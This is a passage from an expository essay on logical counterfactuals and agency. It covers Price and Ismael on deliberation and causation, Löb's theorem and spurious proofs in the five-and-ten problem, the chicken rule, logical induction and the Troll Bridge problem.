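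Price describes a mind that can only watch its own body, as the angel watches the Berliner. He calls it an IGNUS, for "information gathering but not utilising system". It is part of the world it describes, and its predictions interfere with what it predicts. It can work out that there will be footprints if its body walks across a beach, but it can't make its body walk there to leave them. Price suggests that severe depression may give some idea of what this would be like.

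Price also thinks Ismael has explained only half of what she set out to explain. She shows why an agent can expect her acts to have results in the future, but not why she can't act for the sake of the past. Physics provides evidence in both directions of time, since footprints are evidence of an earlier walk and a walk is evidence of later footprints. Price fills in the other half with the point of his doughnut example, that we deliberate before we act.

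Ismael largely accepts the point about control. She uses "agent" in a thin sense that includes even rocks, because some of what happens is what rocks do. She then adds, in stages, the other things deliberators need, which are acts that affect their surroundings, the ability to predict the results, and a mind that uses those predictions for its own ends. She agrees that self-reference alone supplies none of these. She starts from the thin sense to show that deliberation can arise by steps that are not mysterious.

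Ismael resists Price's view more when it comes to the past. Price imagines placing a ready-made agent in a world whose entropy runs the other way. Ismael objects that real agents are physical systems that use up energy and evolved to exploit records, so the direction of their deliberation comes from the thermodynamic gradient. She calls this connection "physical not conceptual". But after corresponding with Price, she came to see why he stresses the agent's own direction. He wants to discourage people from projecting it onto the external world, and to leave room for interpretations of quantum mechanics in which influence also runs backward in time. She agrees with him on both.

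Ismael's point to Zhu about records may answer Price better than the reply she gave Price himself. Price describes a woman who has forgotten where she grew up. If her name is in an old school register in Berlin, then, given the complete visible state of the world, her choice of a doughnut adds no information about her childhood. This gives a reason, independent of when she deliberates, to regard her past as settled. But she has not seen the register, and given only what she knows, her choice might still be evidence of where she grew up. Price's theory concerns her own probabilities while she is choosing, and Ismael's calculation does not determine what those should be.

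### Three ways a concept can depend on its users

In *How do causes depend on us?*, Ismael (2015) examines Price's comparison between "cause" and "foreigner". She grants for the sake of argument that there could be creatures who deliberate in the opposite direction of time and apply "cause" the other way round. She argues that whether this makes our concept of a cause perspectival depends on what kind of dependence we mean.

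An indexical is a word whose reference changes with the occasion of use. In "the meeting starts now", "now" refers to whatever time the speaker says it. Other concepts have a hidden parameter. "The station is nearby" is true only relative to some place, although no word in the sentence refers to that place. "Foreigner" is relative to a country in the same way. In pragmatic dependence, a concept's users play no part in what makes a statement true. Chance is one of Ismael's examples. A claim that a coin has an even chance of landing heads is about the coin, and we need to mention believers with limited information only to explain why anyone uses chances.

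Ismael thinks that "cause" depends on us only pragmatically. Anyone who understands "foreigner" knows that we become foreigners when we cross a border. Competent users of "cause" know nothing comparable about causes, and would be baffled by a headline announcing creatures for whom effects precede causes. The mere possibility of such creatures also doesn't show that the word has a hidden parameter. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different chemical looks and tastes like water and plays the same part in people's lives. Most philosophers concluded that the chemical isn't water, even if the inhabitants call it "water". We could similarly say that Price's creatures use "cause" for a different relation.

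When Ismael tried Price's case on students and friends, reactions were divided, and most had no strong intuition. She suggests that we have never had to settle the matter in our usage, because we have never needed to talk to such creatures. If we met some, we might well start using "cause" with a hidden parameter.

So Ismael sides with Woodward about what makes causal claims true, and with Price about why we make them. She still accepts that the direction of causation is not part of the basic structure of the world, and compares it to simultaneity. Physicists discovered that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on a frame of reference, although we don't mention one when we use the word in ordinary speech. For causation, the equivalent of a frame is a choice of which variables to vary from outside and which to let respond, an idea she takes from the computer scientist Judea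 Pearl. Suppose a law links an earlier quantity x to a later quantity y by the equation y = 2x. We can set x to 3 and find that y is 6, or set y to 6 and find that x is 3. Both calculations are correct, but agents like us have more use for the one that starts from the earlier quantity.

This works for causation because the facts about how each quantity varies with the others remain when we remove the agent's choice of variables. Ismael thinks much less remains for the value of a dollar or the beauty of a rainbow, where describing the human practice may be all we can do. For a logical counterfactual to depend on its user only pragmatically, there would have to be similar facts about how one mathematical truth varies with another, from which a program's point of view could pick out a direction.

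## Not knowing one's own output

People who are still deciding don't yet know what they will choose. A program that is still running seems to be in the same position, since its output is already a mathematical fact but the program may not have worked it out. If ignorance lets a person treat several acts as open, perhaps it also lets a program treat several outputs as open, and "what if I returned 5?" is no stranger than "what if I walked on the beach?" But a program that reasons by proof can learn its output while it is still deliberating, and how it learns this can determine what it chooses.

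### A proof that makes itself true

In proof-based decision theory, an agent chooses by looking for proofs of what each option would bring. Demski and Garrabrant give a small example for the five-and-ten problem. Write A for the agent's output and U for the payout, so that U is 10 if A is 10, and 5 if A is 5. The agent searches for a proof, in Peano arithmetic, of a sentence of this form:

(if A = 5 then U = x) and (if A = 10 then U = y)

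Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10, and "if" is material implication. The agent returns 5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and 10 if a long search finds none.

One would expect the search to fail, because the five is worth less. It succeeds because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, about what a proof system can establish about its own proofs. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable":

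□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it proves anyway. This is surprising because the statement looks like a modest claim that proofs can be trusted, which a system ought to be able to prove for any sentence.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence K that refers to itself and amounts to "if K is provable, then P." Suppose K is provable. Then the system proves "if K is provable, then P." It also proves that K is provable, because it can check any particular proof. So it proves P. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if K is provable, then P is provable." We assumed that it also proves "if P is provable, then P." Together these give "if K is provable, then P", which is K. So the system proves K, and by the reasoning above it also proves P.

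For the two bills, let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The spurious proof goes as follows.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof in which the five pays more than the ten, so A = 5.
3. By the code of the world program, U = 5. So "if A = 5 then U = 5" is true.
4. The agent returns only one output, so "A = 10" is false. That makes "if A = 10 then U = 0" true, since a material implication with a false "if" part is always true.
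5. So P is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only elementary logic and the code of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can reproduce them. It therefore proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
8. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Line 2 assumes that the agent searches long enough. If the agent stops after a fixed time, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which the mathematician Andrew Critch proved.

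The proof is correct. The agent takes the five, so the material implication "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true. Experience won't correct the agent because it never takes the ten, and more thinking won't either. A little doubt about the situation doesn't help much. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that is 95% certain it faces this problem can have the same trouble when it reasons about the case where it does.

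The example is slightly unfair to the agent, because its code takes the ten only by default. A fairer version would look for any proofs about the payouts, shortest first, and then take the better bill. It would take the ten, because the proofs that each bill pays its face value are very short. But this depends on the world being simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev describes a world program with a $5 branch and a $10 branch, where the $10 branch includes a long computation. The computation lengthens the natural proof that the $10 branch is better, but a spurious proof in favour of the $5 branch doesn't need to include it and can stay short. If the long branch paid $0 instead, the agent might choose correctly because of a spurious proof.

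Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traces the danger to what the agent knows about its own search order. The agent must know a good deal about that order to get from "a proof exists" to "the agent will act on it", as line 2 does. This step can't always be available, or the fairer agent could use the same argument to prove that it takes the ten, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.

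P is an example of what Ismael calls positive interference, because it would come true if the agent proved it. On Ismael's account, an agent is free to choose among such self-fulfilling judgements. This agent isn't, because once Peano arithmetic proves that P is true if it is provable, it also proves P, and the agent acts on P without comparing $5 with $10.

### The chicken rule

In 2011 Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, found a way to block such proofs. Slepnev described the method in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. UDT is updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best in advance. Their agent works in three steps.

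1. For each available action, check whether the proof system proves that the agent will not take it. If so, take it at once.
2. For each action, find a payout that the system proves will follow if the agent takes that action.
3. Take the action with the highest payout.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. The agent carries it out with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever finish. A program that searches all possible proofs for a proof of a given statement will finish only if one exists, so the agent can use the oracle to check whether any statement is provable.

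If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, it never proves that this agent will not take an available action, so the agent never has to act on the rule. If the system did prove this about some action, the agent would take the first such action it came to, and the system would have proved something false.

Consistency is a weaker condition than soundness, requiring only that the system never prove both a statement and its negation. The discussion under Slepnev's post includes an argument that consistency is enough for the action, *a*, that the agent checks first.

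1. Suppose the system proves "the agent will not take a."
2. The system can check this proof, so it also proves that it has proved "the agent will not take a."
3. From the agent's code, the system proves that if it has proved "the agent will not take a", the agent takes a.
4. So the system proves "the agent takes a", which contradicts line 1.

The argument doesn't work for the second action, b. The agent gets to b only if the system has not proved that it will avoid a. A consistent system can't prove that there is anything it doesn't prove, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed such systems can't do.

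This gap can cost the agent money. An agent could use Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent, but it proves that the agent will find a proof against a, since an inconsistent system proves everything. It therefore proves that the agent will take a and not b. In fact the agent finds no proof against a, but it finds this proof against b and takes b, whatever b pays. So an agent that follows the chicken rule needs a proof system that is more than consistent. Peano arithmetic is sound, so an agent that uses it is safe from this problem.

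The rule removes the spurious proof about the ten. The world program's code is enough to prove "if A = 10 then U = 10". If the system also proved "if A = 10 then U = 0", it would follow that the agent does not take the ten, which a sound system can't prove about this agent. The agent therefore finds only the real payouts and takes the ten. Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's code, and the same reasoning shows that the agent takes only the opaque box and gets the million.

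An agent can also follow the rule without a separate step for it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that starts with the best possible outcome and checks each policy in turn to see whether it provably leads there. They note that the procedure goes wrong when it evaluates a program that always returns "Low", but can't go wrong in the same way when it evaluates its own options. If Peano arithmetic proved that the procedure would not select some policy, it would also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then select a policy that it provably does not select, which is a contradiction. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a class of agents that have an oracle and know their own search order, looking for the highest payout first is the only search order that guarantees the best choice.

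So the same conditional is reliable when an agent applies it to its own options but unreliable when the agent applies it to those of a fixed program. This fits an agent-perspective account. Ramsey's deliberator also uses material implication, though Price and Weslake require that belief in the conditional not rest merely on thinking the "if" part false. The chicken rule enforces this condition for conditionals about the agent's own acts, because under that rule a sound system never proves that the agent won't do a particular act.

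Enforcing the condition by inspecting proofs is harder. A reader of Slepnev's post suggested rejecting any conditional whose easiest proof first shows that its "if" part is false. Slepnev replied that one could defeat this test by adjusting the proof system to make some proofs longer than others.

### With an oracle and without one

No real machine can contain a halting oracle for every program. If one could, a program could use the oracle to check whether it will itself halt, and then do the opposite. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Nesov presents the chicken rule as a way for an agent to use this trick against predictions of its own decisions.

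With the oracle, the proof system can't prove what the agent will do. A proof that it takes the ten would also give a proof that it doesn't take the five, and the rule excludes that. Slepnev writes that determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach." Without the oracle, the agent is an ordinary program that finishes, so Peano arithmetic proves its output, and adding a rule can't change that. Nesov therefore aims only to keep the agent from finding the proof before it has decided.

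Under his bounded rule, before comparing payouts, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. Suppose, for illustration, that the natural proofs about the payouts are at most 1,000 symbols long, and that this first search covers every proof of up to a little over 2,000 symbols. A spurious proof of 1,000 symbols or fewer could be joined to the natural proof about the same action to show, in little more than 2,000 symbols, that the agent does not take that action. The agent would find this combined proof in its first search and take the action, making the proof's conclusion false. So if the system is sound, no spurious proof is that short, and an agent that takes proofs in order of length will reach the natural ones first.

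The programmer has to know in advance how long the natural proofs are, which isn't necessary for an agent with an oracle. A commenter objected that raising the limit changes the agent's code, which could make proofs about the agent longer, so the limit might never be high enough. Nesov agreed that this was possible. It doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the natural proofs there don't depend on the agent's code.

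A bounded agent's act is still provable, and an observer with a faster computer might well prove it while the agent is deliberating. Spurious proofs also still exist, but they are too long for the agent to find in time. In these respects, the bounded agent is more like a person than the agent with the oracle is, since other people can often predict a person's choices.

The rule also leaves the agent free to make conditional predictions. Nesov's example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. To cooperate safely, a player needs to prove "if I cooperate, so will the other." The player must not prove "I will not cooperate" before deciding, but may still prove the conditional. In a comment, Nesov suggests that an agent may have control over an event when it can predict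 the event given its own decision but not otherwise. This is close to Price's idea of agent probabilities.

### Whether people can predict their own choices

The chicken rule stops an agent from predicting its own act too early. Some philosophers think that deliberation does this by its nature, a view known as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi's *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* defends it against Wlodek Rabinowicz. Levi claims that nobody can coherently deliberate about what to do while predicting what they will do. Wolfgang Spohn had argued in 1977 that a theory of choice should not assign probabilities to the acts an agent is choosing between. James Joyce rejects the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, as does Alan Hájek in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Rabinowicz doubts both that its supporters have made a compelling case and that it would matter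 as much as they think for theories of rational choice.

One argument for the thesis is about betting. If you think there is a 70% chance of rain, you should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it rains. Now suppose the ticket pays if you raise your hand in the next minute. You could pay 95 cents for it, raise your hand and make a profit. The price you would accept depends on how much you mind raising your hand, not on how likely you had thought you were to raise it.

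In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price accept the thesis for theories of this kind, which follow Ramsey in defining degrees of belief by what people are prepared to do. But they think it is trivial to extend such a theory so that the thesis fails. They argue that much of the dispute with Joyce is about words, such as whether to call the state of someone who has just made up their mind an intention, a belief or a prediction. In a companion paper, *Heart of DARCness* (2019), they again trace part of the disagreement to terminology and try to identify a valid core of the thesis.

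There is less room for a verbal dispute about a program, because its search either finds a proof about its own output before it chooses or doesn't. The first agent in this section deliberates, in a sense, by finding a proof from which its own act follows. So a program can predict its act and decide on it together, but the resulting decision can be bad.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that people, too, can be certain of what they will do and still have to decide to do it. Suppose a close friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust your friend's judgement. You believe you will, but you haven't decided to, because you don't yet see the reasons as clearly as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, you don't need to set the prediction aside, and you may even become more confident in it.

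Hieronymi also describes the opposite case, of someone with a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming fatal whatever they do. The outcome is uncertain, but there is nothing to decide. Hieronymi concludes that a future is open to us, in the sense that matters for deciding, when it depends on our decision, even if we are certain what it will be.

One could object that deciding means considering alternatives, and that we can't seriously consider an alternative we are certain won't happen. Hieronymi replies that when we settle whether twice two is four, we reject the answer "no" without entertaining, in any robust sense, the possibility that twice two is not four. It is hard to know what entertaining that possibility would involve.

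This reply may work for the adoption, where the reasons in favour can settle the matter. But the program chooses by comparing payouts, so it also needs a payout for the bill it doesn't take. For a program that knows its own code, returning the other output is as impossible as two times two equalling five, and Hieronymi doesn't explain how to evaluate such an alternative.

Still, the argument casts doubt on whether people rely on ignorance. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar observation about a person who knows they will take the $10. When asked what would happen if they took the $5, the person might say something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind, but they would still see that they would end up with $5. So people can evaluate an option they are sure they won't take. The proof-searching agent can't, because it relies on material implication. The chicken rule makes material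 implication usable by keeping the agent from knowing what it won't do. People seem to use a conditional that doesn't need this protection.

### Openness by design

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell connects self-prediction with the halting problem. Such puzzles usually assume both that some predictor is always right and that an agent can act against the prediction, and we generally have to give up one of these assumptions. The chicken rule gives up the first, as Ismael's box does when it flashes the opposite of the predicted colour. To that extent, the chicken rule is an exact logical counterpart of Ismael's interference.

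But Ismael's agent can overturn a prediction without a special rule, and she can choose whether to do so. An agent that follows the chicken rule has to overturn any proof that it will not take some action, however bad the consequences. A person who hears convincing evidence that they will not jump off a bridge today can agree and keep walking, but this agent would jump if it proved the same about itself. With a sound proof system, it never finds such a proof, but the rule works only because the agent would act against one. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying, because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge", and wonders whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

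An agent can also be unpredictable without choosing anything. Consider a program that follows the chicken rule and then, if it has found no proof against any action, always returns 5. By the argument given earlier, a sound system never proves that this program will not take the ten. The program is as unpredictable to the system as Slepnev's agent, but it doesn't use the payouts. Like Price's observer who never acts, it has no way to pick one outcome over another for a purpose. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a procedure has to be before we call it an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would qualify. Making the rock's message harder to predict would not help it qualify.

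Forcing an agent to be unpredictable can also teach it the wrong lesson. Demski and Garrabrant discuss agents that learn from experience and sometimes try an unusual action to see what happens. A rule related to the chicken rule can produce this exploration by making an agent do something else when it is too sure of its next action. Suppose such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may not foresee a one-off theft, or may see no point in punishing it, so the agent could learn that stealing is worthwhile. But if the agent stole routinely, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it. An unpredictable action may therefore have different consequences from the same action taken reliably.

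### Forgetting on purpose

Chris Leong, who writes on LessWrong, proposes a more direct way to restore an agent's ignorance. Leong argues in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) that if only one act is consistent with everything we know about an agent, then strictly there is no decision to evaluate. We create one by erasing some of what we know until several acts are consistent with the rest, and then we compare those acts. Each resulting case is a complete and consistent description of an agent that could exist, so nobody has to reason about one program giving two different outputs.

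To choose between the two bills, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten with probability 1 − p. Its average payout is then 10 − 5p dollars, which is highest when p is zero, so the agent should take the ten. In particular, it must forget that it maximises money, because that alone would tell it which bill it takes. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten such things while still knowing them.

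Leong's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. One box holds $1,000. A perfect predictor puts $1 million in the other only if the agent would take just that box on seeing the million. An agent that sees the million can therefore infer that it will take one box. If we erase both the agent's decision and the fact that the box is full, two kinds of agent remain. Those that take one box see the million and get it, while those that take both see no million and get $1,000, so taking one box is better.

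It matters how much we erase. Leong adds a second round, in which agents that took one box choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and agents that took both choose between nothing and $10 million. If we erase the fact that the agent maximises money, we can't say what taking both boxes is worth, because some agents that take both will then choose nothing. If we keep that fact, there may again be only one possible act. Leong's solution is to compare policies that cover all the choices, which makes it safe to erase the fact that the agent maximises money.

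A commenter objected that forgetting has so many free parameters that it hardly simplifies the original problem, and asked who is supposed to choose what to erase. A theorist looking at the problem from outside can make that choice by hand, but the agent doesn't have that view. Leong replied that even a method that worked only by hand would be useful if it explained our intuitions about most cases, but admitted to having spent little time on how to choose what to forget.

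The objection is serious, because we can't choose well what to forget without already knowing a good deal about what depends on what. Leong wants to forget only information that doesn't affect the outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, we can forget the agent's code because the payout depends only on which bill it takes. Leong also considers problems in which the payout depends partly on how long the program runs, and there we would have to remember more. To know which kind of problem we are in, we have to know how the payout would change if the agent were different, which is itself a counterfactual question. Goodman found the same circularity in his example of the match.

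Leong's method also changes the question from what would follow if this particular program returned 5 to which kind of agent would do best in its situation, because the agents that remain after the erasure include ones with different code. A person deciding between two jobs doesn't have to choose what to forget about themselves, because there is already so much they haven't worked out.

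## Limited computation and uncertainty about logic

Because computing takes time, a program might also be unsure of its output until it has finished calculating it, just as a person is unsure about next year. It could then treat several outputs as possible without using a chicken rule or forgetting anything.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe two ways of being unsure what a computer will output when you know its algorithm. You may not know its input, for example because it depended on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you may not have done the calculation, for example if the algorithm outputs whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. You have to look to find out how the coin landed, but you can work out the digit by thinking. Uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic settles but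 that you haven't computed.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, since it gives every logical truth probability 1. If the digit is a 7, a reasoner who obeys the theory must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

### A market in sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues replace this demand with a weaker one about betting. In their setup, traders buy and sell shares in the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets each share's price, which is its probability that the sentence is true. If that probability is 50%, anyone can buy a share from the reasoner, or sell one to it, for 50 cents. Each day a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner sets new prices.

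A trader is a rule that turns the prices so far into orders to buy and sell. Its running time on day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the prices if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some bound. An outcome is possible if the sentences proved so far don't rule it out. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits its prices.

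Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders, each with a budget, into a single trader and looks for prices at which that trader makes almost no profit.

Many good habits of reasoning follow from this condition. If the price of a sentence kept swinging up and down, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If nobody can find a quick way to predict late digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10%. And if a fast program produces an endless list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n must approach $1, even if its proof arrives much later. Otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced theorems and profit when the proofs arrived. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen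 and colleagues, 2017), compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. Once Hardy had checked enough of Ramanujan's claims, he could reasonably believe new ones before anybody had proved them.

These guarantees concern the long run. No program can calculate how long the price of a theorem will take to get close to $1 and stay there, because such a program could be used to decide what is provable. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't choose which questions to work on. It has 12 of the 17 desirable features that Garrabrant and colleagues list. They describe one feature, giving reasonable answers about contradictory states of affairs, as "interesting but unclear." A mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might say that some elliptic curves would not be modular, but wouldn't say that everything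 follows. The betting condition doesn't clearly ensure that a logical inductor would do as well, and the program with the two bills needs this kind of answer.

### Prices for one's own acts

Peano arithmetic can describe the reasoner's own algorithm, so the market also trades in sentences about its own prices. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its price today is below 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a friend with a brain scanner who asks how confident you are that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will be less than 80% confident of this very claim. If you are sure either way at ten, you are wrong. They prove that a logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences approach 80%. Each price stays so close to the threshold that the reasoner can't tell which side it will fall on. A trader who could react to arbitrarily small differences in price would profit from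 this, but the definition of a logical inductor requires traders' orders to change smoothly with prices.

This is what Ismael calls negative interference, except that the answer can be a matter of degree. Her computer had to answer "yes" or "no", and either answer was wrong, but a logical inductor can answer with a probability, and there is a probability that works.

Most sentences about a program's output are not like this. Suppose a program faces the same easy choice every day and always takes the same option. A fast program can then list the sentences "it takes that option on day n," which are all theorems. Their prices approach $1, possibly long before the program has finished a given day's calculation. Limited computation therefore doesn't keep an agent unsure of its own act. Demski and Garrabrant likewise write that rejecting logical omniscience "doesn't eliminate the issue." An agent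 of this kind remains unsure mainly when its options look about equally good, because it can predict that it will take an option that looks much better than the others.

### The two bills at market prices

We can turn a logical inductor into an agent by having it take whichever bill has the higher expected payout, given that it takes that bill. These conditional expectations come from market bets that are called off if their condition fails. Suppose the price of A is 40% and the price of "A and B" is 10%, so the probability of B given A is 25%. A trader can bet on B given A by buying one share of "A and B" for 10 cents and a quarter of a share of "not A" for 15 cents. This 25-cent package pays a dollar if A and B are both true, nothing if A is true and B is false, and 25 cents if A is false, which refunds the trader.

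Suppose the agent now chooses between the two bills every day and at first expects only $1 from the ten. It prefers the five, but on 5% of days, picked at random, it takes the bill it doesn't prefer. A trader buys a contract that costs $1 and pays whatever the agent receives if it takes the ten, with a refund if it doesn't. Over 1,000 days the agent takes the ten about 50 times, and the trader gains $9 each time, or about $450 in total. If the price stayed at $1, these gains would continue forever, so the price has to rise until the agent expects $10 from the ten. From then on, the agent takes the ten on 95% of days and averages $9.75 a day.

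Without exploration, this correction isn't guaranteed. If the agent takes the five every day, the price of "it takes the ten today" falls towards zero. That price might one day be one in a million, while the price of "it takes the ten and gets $10" is one in ten million. The agent then assigns a 10% chance to getting $10 if it takes the ten. If it expects to get nothing otherwise, it values the ten at $1 and takes the five. A trader who knows that taking the ten would yield $10 can't profit from betting on it, because the bet is refunded every day the agent takes the five.

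One can prove from the world program's code that nobody can take the ten and get nothing, so the price of that combination also has to approach zero. But it can do so while remaining nine times as high as the price of taking the ten and getting $10. The betting condition constrains the two prices but not their ratio, so in the limit the value of taking the ten is zero divided by zero. A logical inductor that started with different traders might value the ten correctly, and the condition doesn't favour either inductor over the other.

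The agent can explore without a source of randomness by taking the ten whenever the price of "it takes the ten" drops below 5%. That sentence then has the same form as the one about the brain scanner, so its price approaches 5%, and the agent explores on about one day in twenty. Exploration has to be unpredictable to the agent in this way. Otherwise, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, the agent could treat the days it explores as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the other days.

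An agent that explores forever will also eventually try every action, including pressing a button that destroys the world, if there is one. A person can form a sensible opinion about what the button would do without pressing it.

### The troll under the bridge

Even a well-informed agent can reason badly about an act it has good reason to take. *Troll Bridge* (2019), a post by Demski, describes a problem and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, for a utility of 10, or stay, for a utility of 0. If the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, a troll will destroy the bridge and the agent will get −10 instead. Hardly anyone doubts that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so crossing looks safe.

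The agent decides by searching for proofs, starting with the highest payoff. It crosses if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays if Peano arithmetic proves that staying yields 10. It then does the same for a payoff of 0 and for each lower payoff. If it finds no proof, it stays. Searching this way protects an agent from spurious proofs about the two bills, as the chicken rule does.

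Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payout is −10".

1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Staying provably pays 0, so the agent crosses only if Peano arithmetic proves that crossing pays 10 or that it pays 0.
3. The payout can't be two different numbers. So either of these proofs, joined to the proof of B, gives a proof that the agent does not cross.
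4. A material implication with a false "if" part is true. So Peano arithmetic also proves "if the agent crosses, the payout is 10".
5. Peano arithmetic can check that proof, and it can prove from the agent's code that the agent crosses if there is such a proof. So it proves that the agent crosses.
6. Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The troll destroys the bridge, and the payout is −10.
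7. So if B is provable, then B is true.
8. Peano arithmetic can reproduce lines 1 to 7. By Löb's theorem, which turns a proof of "if B is provable, then B is true" into a proof of B, it proves B.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a better payout for crossing, so it stays. The post's argument differs slightly in that it applies Löb's theorem within the supposition that the agent crosses. One reader objected that this step is not valid in general. The version above avoids this problem by first supposing that B is provable.

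This agent's refusal to cross is unsurprising, since the bridge is safe only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that it is. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would collapse troubles Demski. The agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The reader who objected to that use of Löb's theorem also pointed out that the argument fails if the agent's code makes it cross when it finds no proof. Demski replied that one can then change the troll to destroy the bridge when the agent crosses by default, too. In each version, the troll punishes crossing "for a dumb reason".

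### An agent that can weigh risks

A similar argument applies to an agent that uses probabilities, even though such an agent should be able to cross as a calculated risk. If it is 99% sure that the bridge will hold, crossing has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

Suppose this agent gives probability zero to anything that logic refutes. It follows a version of the chicken rule, so it crosses if it gives crossing probability zero, and it stays if it gives staying probability zero. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected payout conditional on taking that act, and it stays if the two tie. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

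Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and that it crosses anyway. It can't have crossed to get a better outcome, because it was certain that crossing yields −10 and staying yields 0. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll destroys the bridge. Therefore, if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it.

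The agent refuses to cross however small the loss. Even if a destroyed bridge meant losing only a millionth of a unit, it would forgo the gain of 10, because it is certain that crossing would bring the loss and so never weighs a small chance of it against a large gain.

Exploration doesn't help if the troll also destroys the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the argument from Löb's theorem and stops. An agent that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning can avoid this if it starts out expecting a good reward from crossing, because it then crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing.

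Some readers thought the agent was right. One argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving that its logic is consistent. The reader concluded that the bridge would collapse, because only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency. Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. But the player reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and concludes that the move must be bad.

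Demski conceded that it can make sense to expect more mistakes after a foolish move if there is an independent reason to think the move foolish. The reasoning is circular if the move looks foolish only because making it would show that the player is a fool. An agent that decides by proof arguably has an independent reason, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe. The agent that weighs risks has no such reason, and its certainty is much harder to defend.

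### Counterfactuals as separate beliefs

In both versions, the agent evaluates crossing by adding "I cross" to what it knows and seeing what follows. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), also by Demski, proposes that agents should evaluate their acts with a separate set of beliefs about what would happen, which they don't derive from their other beliefs. The model is probability theory, whose inventors needed only a few rules of coherence, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and didn't have to say which probabilities were objectively correct. Demski thinks that many different counterfactual beliefs can likewise be rational, and that theorists should look for the constraints that rational ones share.

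The basic constraint is that if B is true, then anything that would be true if B were true is in fact true. So an agent can cross to test its belief about what would happen if it crossed.

This is enough to block the argument about the troll. Suppose the agent believes that it would get 10 if it crossed, but can also prove that crossing pays −10. The proof changes what it expects given that it crosses, but need not change what it believes would happen if it crossed. So it may still cross because crossing looks like a good idea, in which case the troll has no reason to destroy the bridge and the agent gets 10. The supposed proof therefore no longer makes its own conclusion true, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

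Demski uses a small version of Newcomb's problem to show that one basic constraint leaves a great deal undetermined. One box always holds $1, and the other holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both.

| | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the prediction fixed | $5 | $6 |
| Letting the prediction follow the act | $10 | $1 |

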